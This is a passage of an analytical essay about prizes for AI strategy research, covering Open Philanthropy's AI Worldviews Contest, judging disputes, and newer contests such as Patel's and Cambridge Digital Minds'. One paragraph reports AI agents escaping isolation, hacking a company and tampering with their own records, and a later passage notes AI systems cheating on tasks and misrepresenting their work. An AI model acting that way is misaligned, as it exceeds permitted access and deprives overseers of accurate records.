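All six were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was, and only the essay on interest rates was mainly about timing. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on timing, said he would have liked to know in advance that the judges were more interested in risk.

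Schukraft cautioned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and that they rewarded some partly for arguing clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected. He could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing other winners, as one would expect from the NeurIPS experiments. He also asked researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to what the funder wanted next. Zach Stein-Perlman thought that some of the winning essays had hopeless methods or offered very weak evidence, and worried that readers would defer to the choice anyway because of the funder's high status.

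The funder also gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) a $75,000 recognition prize, larger than any of the six contest awards, for a tournament in which participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. By the funder's own account, the strongest criticism therefore came from outside the contest. The tournament took several months and many participants, and few people would organise something like that in the hope of winning $50,000.

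### Judges with a shared outlook

Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asked for a broader panel of judges. In a comment on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), he said that the funder, and effective altruists in general, held strong and unusual views about the future of AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good.) He argued that the contest would be more credible if the judges' views were closer to those of the field as a whole.

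Supporters of a broader panel added that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they deliberate, especially if the members chose to join and talk mostly online. If such a group judged its own contest, the results would probably confirm its opinions. They suggested a panel with only one or two of the funder's employees, alongside academics, people from industry and perhaps some policymakers. They also wanted the rules to allow at least six months for original research and not to discourage entries over 5,000 words.

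Schukraft replied that he worried about groupthink too. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the funder's worldview, and acknowledged that the judges might miss an excellent point because it came in an unfamiliar style. The funder had considered outside judges, but it wanted the entries to update its own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. He said the funder was also working directly with people who disagreed about AI risk to find out exactly where they differed.

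Another reader argued more sharply against outside judges. If the funder appointed a social conservative, an entrant could win with arguments that convinced her but not the funder, and the funder would have gained nothing. The other side replied that the arguments the funder finds convincing may not be the correct ones.

Schukraft's reply is sound if the aim is to learn which arguments affect the people who make the grants, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether those people are wrong, because they are least likely to notice a mistake they all share. The published ranges were wide, but nobody on the panel put the probability of catastrophe near 1% or 90%. A judge at 1% might have seen the strength of a sceptical essay that the others found merely interesting, and a judge at 90% might have noticed its flaws.

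The Future Fund's superforecaster jury was a sensible compromise. The fund's staff would still have judged the arguments by their effect on the fund, and outsiders could have paid an entrant whom the staff had wrongly turned down. Including the jury in the later contest would have required extra money and judging time. In November 2022 a commenter called Michael Cohen, presumably the later prizewinner, suggested another inexpensive safeguard, in which anonymous reviewers would send their comments to the entrants, who could reply before the reviewers decided. This would have given an entrant with an unfamiliar style a chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

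### What the contest changed at the funder

Readers wanted to know whether the winning essays had made the funder less worried. Schukraft answered that the funder had no single view on these questions and that, even among the judges, he wouldn't say the entries had collectively moved opinions "a ton". All six essays pointed towards less concern, so their effects can't have cancelled out. The judges may have already known most of the arguments, or they may have admired the essays without believing them.

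Another reader asked which entries had changed a judge's mind, and how. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an answer or linked any change in its grants to the contest. It recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's research, but that was in December 2022, before the contest opened.

The silence made the contest less useful to everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped to run the AI Alignment Prize, pointed out that nobody knew which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected. He expected the opportunity to be wasted by default, after entrants and judges had both done a lot of work. The funder could have avoided much of this with very little effort by having each judge write down a credence before and after reading each finalist's entry, then publishing the numbers without names. This would also have shown whether the 67% criterion had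 rewarded any real changes of mind.

Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, but it hadn't occurred to him to enter it. A rule that pays for changes of belief also suits rebuttals poorly. If an essay moves a judge from 20% to 12% and a reply moves him back to 20%, the reply has corrected an error but left the judge where he began. A funder could set aside part of the prize pool for the best reply to each finalist.

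### The winning claims in 2026

Economists have examined the claim about interest rates most closely. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) sets out the reasoning. People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now, and people who expect AI to kill them see little point in saving. Both expectations push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

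In a standard textbook model, the real interest rate is roughly

*δ* + *γ* × *growth*

where *δ* is people's impatience and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *δ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% takes the real rate from 3% to 12%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about another point. Long-term rates were nowhere near that high, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

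The judges' choice surprised several readers. Daniel Eth, who later co-wrote Forethought's analysis of *r*, thought it was obvious without any analysis that markets weren't expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett thought it was useful to test an obvious belief but doubted the mechanism, because investors excited about AI might save more to buy a share of the gains, which would lower interest rates. Sanders defended the essay as real but imperfect evidence, since people with a lot of money at stake had reason to get the answer right.

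Later research has made the mechanism look less certain. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) gives the abstract of a study that found long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the winners' model, this would mean that impressive new AI systems made investors expect less growth or less danger. That is possible but would be strange, and the model may be leaving something out.

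A newer model is a more direct challenge. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The model allows for differences between people and assumes that AI can automate most human labour. One possible reason for the fall in rates is that people who expected to lose their wages would save as much as they could. If this model is right, a funder can learn little from low rates about when AGI will arrive.

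None of this shows that the essay was wrong about the date, since the 30 years in its title run until 2053. Its either-or conclusion also allows for fast progress if markets are mistaken. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research, so it looks more plausible than it did in 2023 that markets were slow to price in AI progress.

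Readers found a more technical weakness in Bates's essay, which combined many people's estimates for each step on the way to a catastrophe. The first complaint was that he averaged them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a lower answer than an ordinary average when most estimates are small and falls to zero if a single person answers 0%. Stein-Perlman said the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean because it has the better record in forecasting, and thought the real mistake was treating the steps as independent.

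Averaging forecasts for each step toward a catastrophe and then multiplying them can understate the risk if the forecasts aren't independent. Suppose there are two steps, and one forecaster gives each step 90% while another gives each 10%. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If an analyst averages each step first and then multiplies, the answer is 50% × 50%, or 25%. It is 16 points lower only because the analyst ignored that people who think one step likely tend to think the other likely too. Outsiders checked this part of the essay within days of the award, much as they had checked the winning data in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

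Pope's essay is harder to score. He argued that humans leapt ahead of other animals once they could pass substantial knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI training has no equivalent bottleneck whose removal would cause a similar leap. A critic replied that an AI system near human level could deceive people or reflect on its own training, so even a gradual rise through that range might be dangerous. That dispute is about systems more capable than any that existed in 2023, and rapid progress since then doesn't settle it, because both sides can accept rapid progress. Wheaton's figure of less than 1% "by default" is also hard to score, because people would first have to agree on which training methods count as the default.

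### What the winners and other entrants did next

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned their essay into an academic paper in November 2023, with new evidence and a somewhat different emphasis. Cohen wrote an updated version of his essay with Marcus Hutter. Hutter's earlier paper with Everitt had won money from the AI Alignment Prize.

Halperin, Tom Davidson and two others later wrote the 2026 paper on when automated AI research would produce explosive growth. Beckstead had cited Davidson's earlier report on the subject in support of his own views. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, dates from April 2025, when Halperin was at Stanford. The paper presents one of the more detailed models of how an explosion could happen. It doesn't contradict Halperin's essay, which won a prize in a contest for sceptical arguments, because the essay was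 about what investors expect and the paper works out what would follow from automation.

There is little reason to credit the contest with the later paper. Halperin was already an economist working on AI and growth when he won, and his share of the $50,000 was small compared with the cost of several years' research. The prize may have influenced the essay itself. In November 2022, before the rules existed, he and other readers asked whether work published since September would be eligible. This shows he was interested in the prize, but he may have planned to publish the essay anyway.

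An entrant to the Future Fund's contest who writes as porby gave the clearest statement about a counterfactual effect. He said it was extremely unlikely that he would have written his entry without the prize or some other payment. He still did all the AI safety research covered by his part-time grant, so the time for the essay came out of unrelated business. In his case the promise of money was enough to get an essay written, though the fund probably never paid anyone.

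Stein-Perlman doubted that this was typical. He was sceptical that such contests add much good work beyond what the entrants would otherwise have done, or that they direct researchers and money to better places. Porby's account is evidence against the first doubt, but only for one person, and no organiser has surveyed the other entrants. Porby also noticed that seeing another prize gave him a reason to keep his ideas to himself, so that his entry would seem more original. He published them anyway, but other people in his position may have waited, and a count of entries wouldn't show that.

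## Essay and research prizes on AI strategy since 2024

The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy offered their prizes because they were about to spend large sums and feared being wrong. Most later funders of AI strategy prizes have had less money and different aims, such as hiring a researcher or bringing scholars into a new subject.

The paper that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026 lists many open questions about an intelligence explosion, which would have made it a natural occasion for a new prize. But neither the paper nor their summary page at GovAI offers money for answers. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*, an Italian news report, names the paper's host as the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. If GovAI, the Cambridge programme or Forethought, where one of the authors works, has announced a prize for follow-up research elsewhere,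 it has attracted little notice.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends verification competitions. These are the closest thing to a prize, but they are only a proposal, so no one can enter them. A consortium led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would launch the competitions and arrange shared test hardware for government, companies and nonprofits. If entrants could use that hardware, a small team wouldn't need its own chips to compete.

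### What the recent contests ask for

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. The 2025 Essays on Longtermism competition offered $2,000 for work on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally.

Several larger contests followed. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for short answers to any of four questions. The newsletter ChinaTalk offered the same amount in its *AI + Nukes $20k Essay Contest!* and ran two more contests with money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In late November 2026, Cambridge Digital Minds, a group at the University of Cambridge, opened its *Inter-AI Morality Prize*.

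Two other prizes are less closely related to strategy research. OSPAIC's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* announces a prize for the best paper at a philosophy conference. Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026) invited students and beginners to take a free 90-minute course and then imagine a realistic world that AI had changed for the better.

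| Contest | Subject | Form of entry | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI progress, profits, philanthropy or national strategy | Up to 1,000 words | $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000 |
| ChinaTalk | AI and nuclear weapons | About 2,500 to 4,000 words, or a project | Shares of $20,000 |
| ChinaTalk | China and AI | Ideas, proposals and writing pitches | $50,000 pool |
| ChinaTalk | Testing AI models for foreign policy work | Evaluation protocols | $25,000 pool |
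| Cambridge Digital Minds | How AI systems treat one another | 1,500 to 5,000 words | $20,000, $10,000 and $2,500, with possible grants |
| OSPAIC | Philosophy of AI and computing | Conference paper | $10,000 |
| Existential Hope | A good future with AI | An imagined world | $5,000 and five awards of $1,000 |

One of Patel's questions was why AI progress has been fast even though some people had expected, a couple of years earlier, that reinforcement learning would become less productive, and what they had overlooked. Companies improve their models partly through this method, in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. As tasks get longer, a model has to do days of work before anyone can tell whether the work is correct. If each task takes one hour, 100 hours of work produce 100 results to learn from, but if each takes 50 hours, they produce only two. Companies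 had also already multiplied the computing power they used for this kind of training many times over, and couldn't immediately do so again.

A good answer would help someone estimate how quickly AI research could speed itself up. Judges could check parts of it against published results, but the best evidence is in AI companies' training records, which most entrants can't see.

Another question is how AI companies could start making money. A single model may earn back its training cost, but a company that doesn't train a bigger one stops earning after about three months. If progress slowed enough for companies to stop spending, free rival models could catch up, partly by learning from the leaders' outputs, and customers could easily switch to them. The answer matters for governance because a company that needs constant progress to survive would probably resist a slowdown.

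Patel also asked what the leader of a country outside the AI supply chain, such as India or Nigeria, should do. Another question was what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its stake in OpenAI, which he valued at $180 billion. Judges could hardly check an answer to either question. For the foundation, he wanted a concrete strategy and not just an important cause, which at least gives critics something specific to attack. If an essay led the foundation to move $180 million, a thousandth of its stake, from something useless to something useful, the gain would be 9,000 times the prize pool. But Patel doesn't run the foundation, whereas the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest worked for the organisation whose grants they hoped to improve.

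ChinaTalk's nuclear contest had judges with government experience. Pranay Vaddi had handled nuclear policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and Chris McGuire had once been the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear weapons and arms control policy. A reader of the Future Fund's announcement had complained that a contest about probabilities wouldn't draw out this kind of knowledge. Someone who has worked on arms control can probably tell whether inspectors could carry out a proposed scheme, but may have no special insight into how fast AI will advance. The call also welcomed essays arguing that AI wouldn't change anything.

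The contest's standard was otherwise almost entirely a matter of taste, since it asked for "whatever you think we'll think is worth a share of the prize pool". The contest is close to what Terwiesch and Xu call an ideation project.

Entries to the $25,000 contest for evaluation protocols were easier to check. The protocols were meant to help people in foreign policy and national security learn what AI models can do. Judges could have two diplomats test the same model with the same protocol and see whether they reached the same conclusion. Finding out whether the test led to better diplomacy would take much longer.

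### Hiring through a contest

Patel wrote that the "not-so-secret point" of his contest was to hire a research collaborator. He expected an ordinary job advertisement to bring in 1,000 résumés, none of which would show whether the applicant could make sense of a lot of technical arguments. ChinaTalk also used its $50,000 contest to recruit researchers and writers.

A contest used this way doesn't need to produce a correct answer, because an essay that reaches the wrong conclusion can still show that its author reasons well. Similarly, the Alignment Awards paid $11,000 for an entry whose proposal a judge thought unpromising. The employer can then watch the person work, and will learn more from that than from the essay.

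Judging errors also matter less. In the earlier illustration, three judges often failed to pick the best of 100 essays but nearly always ranked it in their top ten. An employer who interviews those ten authors therefore has a good chance of meeting whoever wrote the best essay, even if someone else wins first prize.

People who didn't want the job could still win Patel's award, and winning didn't guarantee a job offer. The best essay might come from a professor who didn't want to move to San Francisco, where Patel would prefer the researcher to work.

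A thousand-word essay can show whether someone thinks clearly and learns quickly, both of which Patel wanted. He told people not to let a lack of expertise deter them. But the job would also involve building up context on many questions and working through rebuttals, and a short essay reveals little about whether an entrant will spend weeks checking a dataset or admit that an earlier conclusion was wrong. A paid trial for a few top entrants would test those habits better.

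Essay prizes take up a lot of applicants' time, most of it unpaid. If 300 people each spent ten hours on an essay for Patel's $20,000, they would earn less than $7 an hour on average, and 297 of them would get nothing. Applying for a job that asks only for a résumé takes far less time. The losing essays might still be useful to other people, but Patel promised to publish only the winning entry and possibly the runners-up.

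An evaluator can easily check whether a contest led to a hire, but it is harder to tell what the hire achieved for the field. Someone hired from finance gives AI strategy one more researcher. If she already studied the same questions at a think tank, the field is no larger, though she may be more useful in the new job.

### A prize that can lead to a grant

Cambridge Digital Minds asks how AI systems will treat one another and how they should. Its organisers think this is worth studying because cooperation and conflict between AI systems could have large effects on people. They also argue that if AI systems can have lives that go better or worse for them, how they treat one another matters for their own sake. Such systems could one day outnumber all other beings whose welfare counts.

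Considerate behaviour between AI systems isn't always good for people. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A norm that made AI systems more loyal to each other could make such incidents worse. The organisers especially encourage entries that connect the subject to AI safety, and this tension would be a good topic.

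The call accepts experiments, benchmarks, predictions, legal analysis, and designs for institutions that would govern groups of AI systems. Judges assess originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance, but the call doesn't list their weights. If a benchmark scored 9 out of 10 for rigour and 5 for usefulness, an essay on law scored the reverse, and they tied on everything else, the winner would depend on which of the two criteria the judges privately valued more. Open Philanthropy partly avoided this problem by announcing the weight of each criterion.

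The judges include Lucius Caviola of Cambridge, Caspar Kaiser of Warwick and Cambridge Digital Minds, and Jeff Sebo of New York University. They read entries without the authors' names and don't score work by their current students, recent co-authors or close collaborators. These precautions are sensible, but in a subject this new a judge may well recognise who wrote an entry.

The most unusual feature is the follow-on funding. Entrants can attach a plan of up to 300 words for developing their idea further, and the organisers expect to give projects $10,000 to $300,000 each. Entrants who don't win a prize are also eligible.

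This would help with expensive research, which contests are bad at funding. In Tullock's model, nobody spends more than a quarter of the prize on an entry, so a $20,000 first prize would not get anyone to run a $100,000 experiment on how hundreds of AI agents share resources. But an entrant could run a small pilot, write it up for the contest, and then use a grant to pay for the full experiment. The funder would already have seen some of the applicant's work, which would help it decide whom to trust.

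The grants could also attract people who wouldn't compete for the prizes. A postdoctoral researcher with a 3% chance of first prize would win $600 on average, which hardly pays for a week's work. A 5% chance of a $100,000 grant might be worth much more to her, because the grant could pay her salary for a year, even though she would have to do the research to earn it.

Cambridge entries must not have appeared in public before the call opened, though an author can still submit a paper that was half-written by then. Open Philanthropy's AI contest had accepted essays published months before it opened, some of which the prize can't have prompted. Cambridge entrants can publish after the call opens, so they can share a paper in December and submit it in May. They might still keep it to themselves to make it look more original, as porby was tempted to do.

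The organisers will invite the finalists, normally three, to a workshop in Cambridge in August 2027 and announce the winners there. They will pay for up to two authors per entry to travel. For a newcomer, meeting people who already work on the subject could be worth more than the $2,500 third prize.

OSPAIC will award its prize at a conference in Washington in June 2027. The prize probably has little effect on what philosophers write, because most of them would submit a paper anyway for the chance to present it. But the conference has to review papers whether or not there is a prize, so judging takes relatively little extra work.

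### When an essay takes two hours

Until recently, many people stayed out of essay contests because writing a readable essay took too much work. AI systems have removed most of that work, which changes the basic economics of these contests.

Suppose a contest has a single prize of $20,000, and an essay takes 40 hours at $50 an hour. Entering costs $2,000 worth of time, so it makes sense only for someone with at least a one-in-ten chance of winning. If everyone is equally good, about ten people enter. Now suppose an AI system does the drafting and a person spends only two hours on the essay. Entering costs $100, a one-in-200 chance is enough, and up to 200 people enter.

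Suppose entrants put in $20,000 worth of time in total, whether they write 10 essays or spend less time on each and write 200. If three judges each spend an hour on every essay, at $100 an hour, judging costs $3,000 for 10 essays and $60,000 for 200. The organiser therefore bears a much larger share of a contest's total cost when essays are cheaper to write.

Judges also can no longer sort entries quickly by how well they are written. In a hypothetical pool of 100 essays, 20 contain a real contribution. Before AI systems could write well, perhaps 16 of those 20 were well written, along with 16 of the other 80, so half of the well-written essays were worth reading. If AI help raises those numbers to 19 and 72, only about one in five well-written essays is worth reading, which is hardly better than picking at random.

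Language models may also make the entries more alike. Patel complained that, on ambiguous questions, the models find five plausible answers but can't identify which factor is crucial. If 200 entrants ask similar models the same question, many of them may start from the same five answers. If an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of five independent ideas has an expected quality of 0.83, compared with 0.995 for the best of 200. Even without such tools, many entries to the contest on eliciting latent knowledge explored the same few approaches.

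AI help also has advantages for a contest. Cambridge Digital Minds accepts entries from any country but only in English, and a researcher who writes English badly can now compete on her ideas. AI help might also make her less tempted to polish her prose when she should be checking her assumptions, because she gains nothing from extra polishing if every rival's essay is equally polished. She may spend the time she saves on checking if judges can notice that work. If they can't, she has a reason to find another way to impress them or to stop early.

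Small participation payments, like the $200 that Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes offered, have become riskier. Someone could now produce a plausible entry in a few minutes and collect the money, and the organiser would have trouble proving bad faith. A funder that still wanted to reduce the risk for honest entrants could limit the payment to those who reached a second round.

### Rules on using AI

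Recent contests have different rules on the use of AI. Patel let entrants use language models to help with research. Cambridge Digital Minds allows AI in both research and writing, but entrants must say how they used it. Only people may be authors, and they are responsible for everything in the entry. OSPAIC doesn't accept papers written by AI. By contrast, ChinaTalk let entrants to its nuclear contest submit a project instead of an essay, and the host's first idea was something "vibecoded", meaning software made by describing it to an AI system.

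The right rule on AI help depends on what the organiser wants. A funder that only wants to know whether a treaty could work has little reason to care who wrote the best analysis. An employer needs to know what the applicant contributed, but if the job involves using AI systems every day, an essay written with their help is a fairly realistic test. An organiser who wants more philosophers to think about AI gains little from a paper that took its author hardly any thought.

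A ban is difficult to enforce because judges usually can't prove that a model wrote something. It is also difficult to apply to a paper whose author worked out the argument and had a model write the sentences. A conference has an advantage because authors present their papers and the audience can ask questions. Someone who didn't understand her own argument would probably struggle to answer them.

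Judges may score an essay lower than an equally good one because its author admits that a model wrote most of the text. Entrants in the next contest will then have a reason to admit less. An organiser could avoid this by keeping disclosure statements from the judges until they have finished scoring. It could then compare the scores of entries written with a lot of help and with little, and future organisers would learn more from this than from any rule. Making authors responsible for the content is easier to enforce than disclosure, since a judge who finds an invented quotation doesn't need to know whether a person or a model made it up.

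### Questions that models answer badly

Patel focused on the questions rather than the rules. He chose questions because he had found the models' answers to them unsatisfying. If a model can't write a winning essay by itself, an entrant who adds nothing to its answer should lose, and the organiser doesn't need to know how the entrant used it.

This works only if "unsatisfying" means "bad". Some strategic questions have five plausible answers, and a model that lists all five may accurately describe what people know. A judge who dislikes such answers might reward an essay that confidently picks the wrong one.

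The questions can also become outdated before the deadline if a newer model answers them better. An organiser could put each question to the best available models on the day the contest closes and include their answers, unlabelled, among the entries. Any essay that judges ranked below a model's answer would have given the funder nothing it couldn't have had for a few dollars. The rankings would also roughly measure the prize's counterfactual effect, since model answers finishing in the top three would show that the funder didn't need the contest.

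The evidence on how well AI systems do open-ended research is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite an early automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. They add that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to one problem in AI safety research than human experts did.

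Neither result shows that a model could win an essay contest. Workshops usually have lower standards than main conferences, and in AI research a system can quickly test whether an idea works. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success.

Most essays on AI strategy contain no experiments that could give entrants this kind of feedback. They have to decide which consideration matters, find the weak point in an argument and recognize when the evidence is too weak. Patel's complaint about models concerned this kind of judgement.

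AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI research, but they have many weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An entrant who relies on a model for a statistical analysis could therefore submit false results without knowing it, and judges who read only the essay could not tell.

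Organisers might also use AI systems to screen entries, for example by having a model choose 100 of 1,000 for people to read. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Those predictions could be checked against experimental results, but nobody has a comparable record of which essays on pausing AI development turned out to be right. Entrants could also have the same model revise their essays until it gave them a high score, and the judges would then mostly see essays tailored to that model's scoring.

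### What judges have time to read

A length limit is the simplest way to keep a large number of entries manageable. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read an answer to one of Patel's questions in four minutes and 1,000 answers in about 67 hours. Reading 1,000 entries of 5,000 words, the maximum for the Cambridge prize, would take about 333 hours.

Cambridge Digital Minds asks for a summary of up to 250 words as well, which could save most of that time. A judge could read 1,000 summaries in about 17 hours, choose the best 50 and read those in full in another 17. But summaries are the part of an entry that AI systems write most easily, and a careful author who admits that the evidence is weak may lose to one who promises a breakthrough. Each judge could therefore also read a few randomly chosen entries in full. If some of these were as good as the chosen 50, the organiser would know that the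 summaries were a poor guide.

A 1,000-word limit gives an entrant enough room to explain one good idea about why AI progress didn't slow down, but hardly enough to describe a dataset, test an assumption and answer an objection. Someone estimating the returns to software research would have to leave out most of what a judge needs to check. The Cambridge prize excludes references and appendices from its word count and accepts code and data as extra material. Judges can then check the details of only the few entries that might win.

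Organisers can also limit how much each person submits. Patel allowed one entry each. Cambridge Digital Minds lets each person be an author of up to two entries and win only one prize. Such limits hardly mattered when an essay took weeks to write, but one person with an AI system can now draft fifty in a day. The limits don't help if thousands of people each send in one essay, and they stop a researcher with five good ideas from submitting them all.

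Talking to the finalists may be a better use of a judge's time than reading more text. Half an hour with each of ten finalists takes only five hours, and the judge can ask what would change their minds or which part of their argument they trust least. Authors who have thought hard about the question can usually answer. However, the conversations would end the anonymity that protects unknown entrants and would favour people who speak well, so judges should record their essay scores before meeting anyone.
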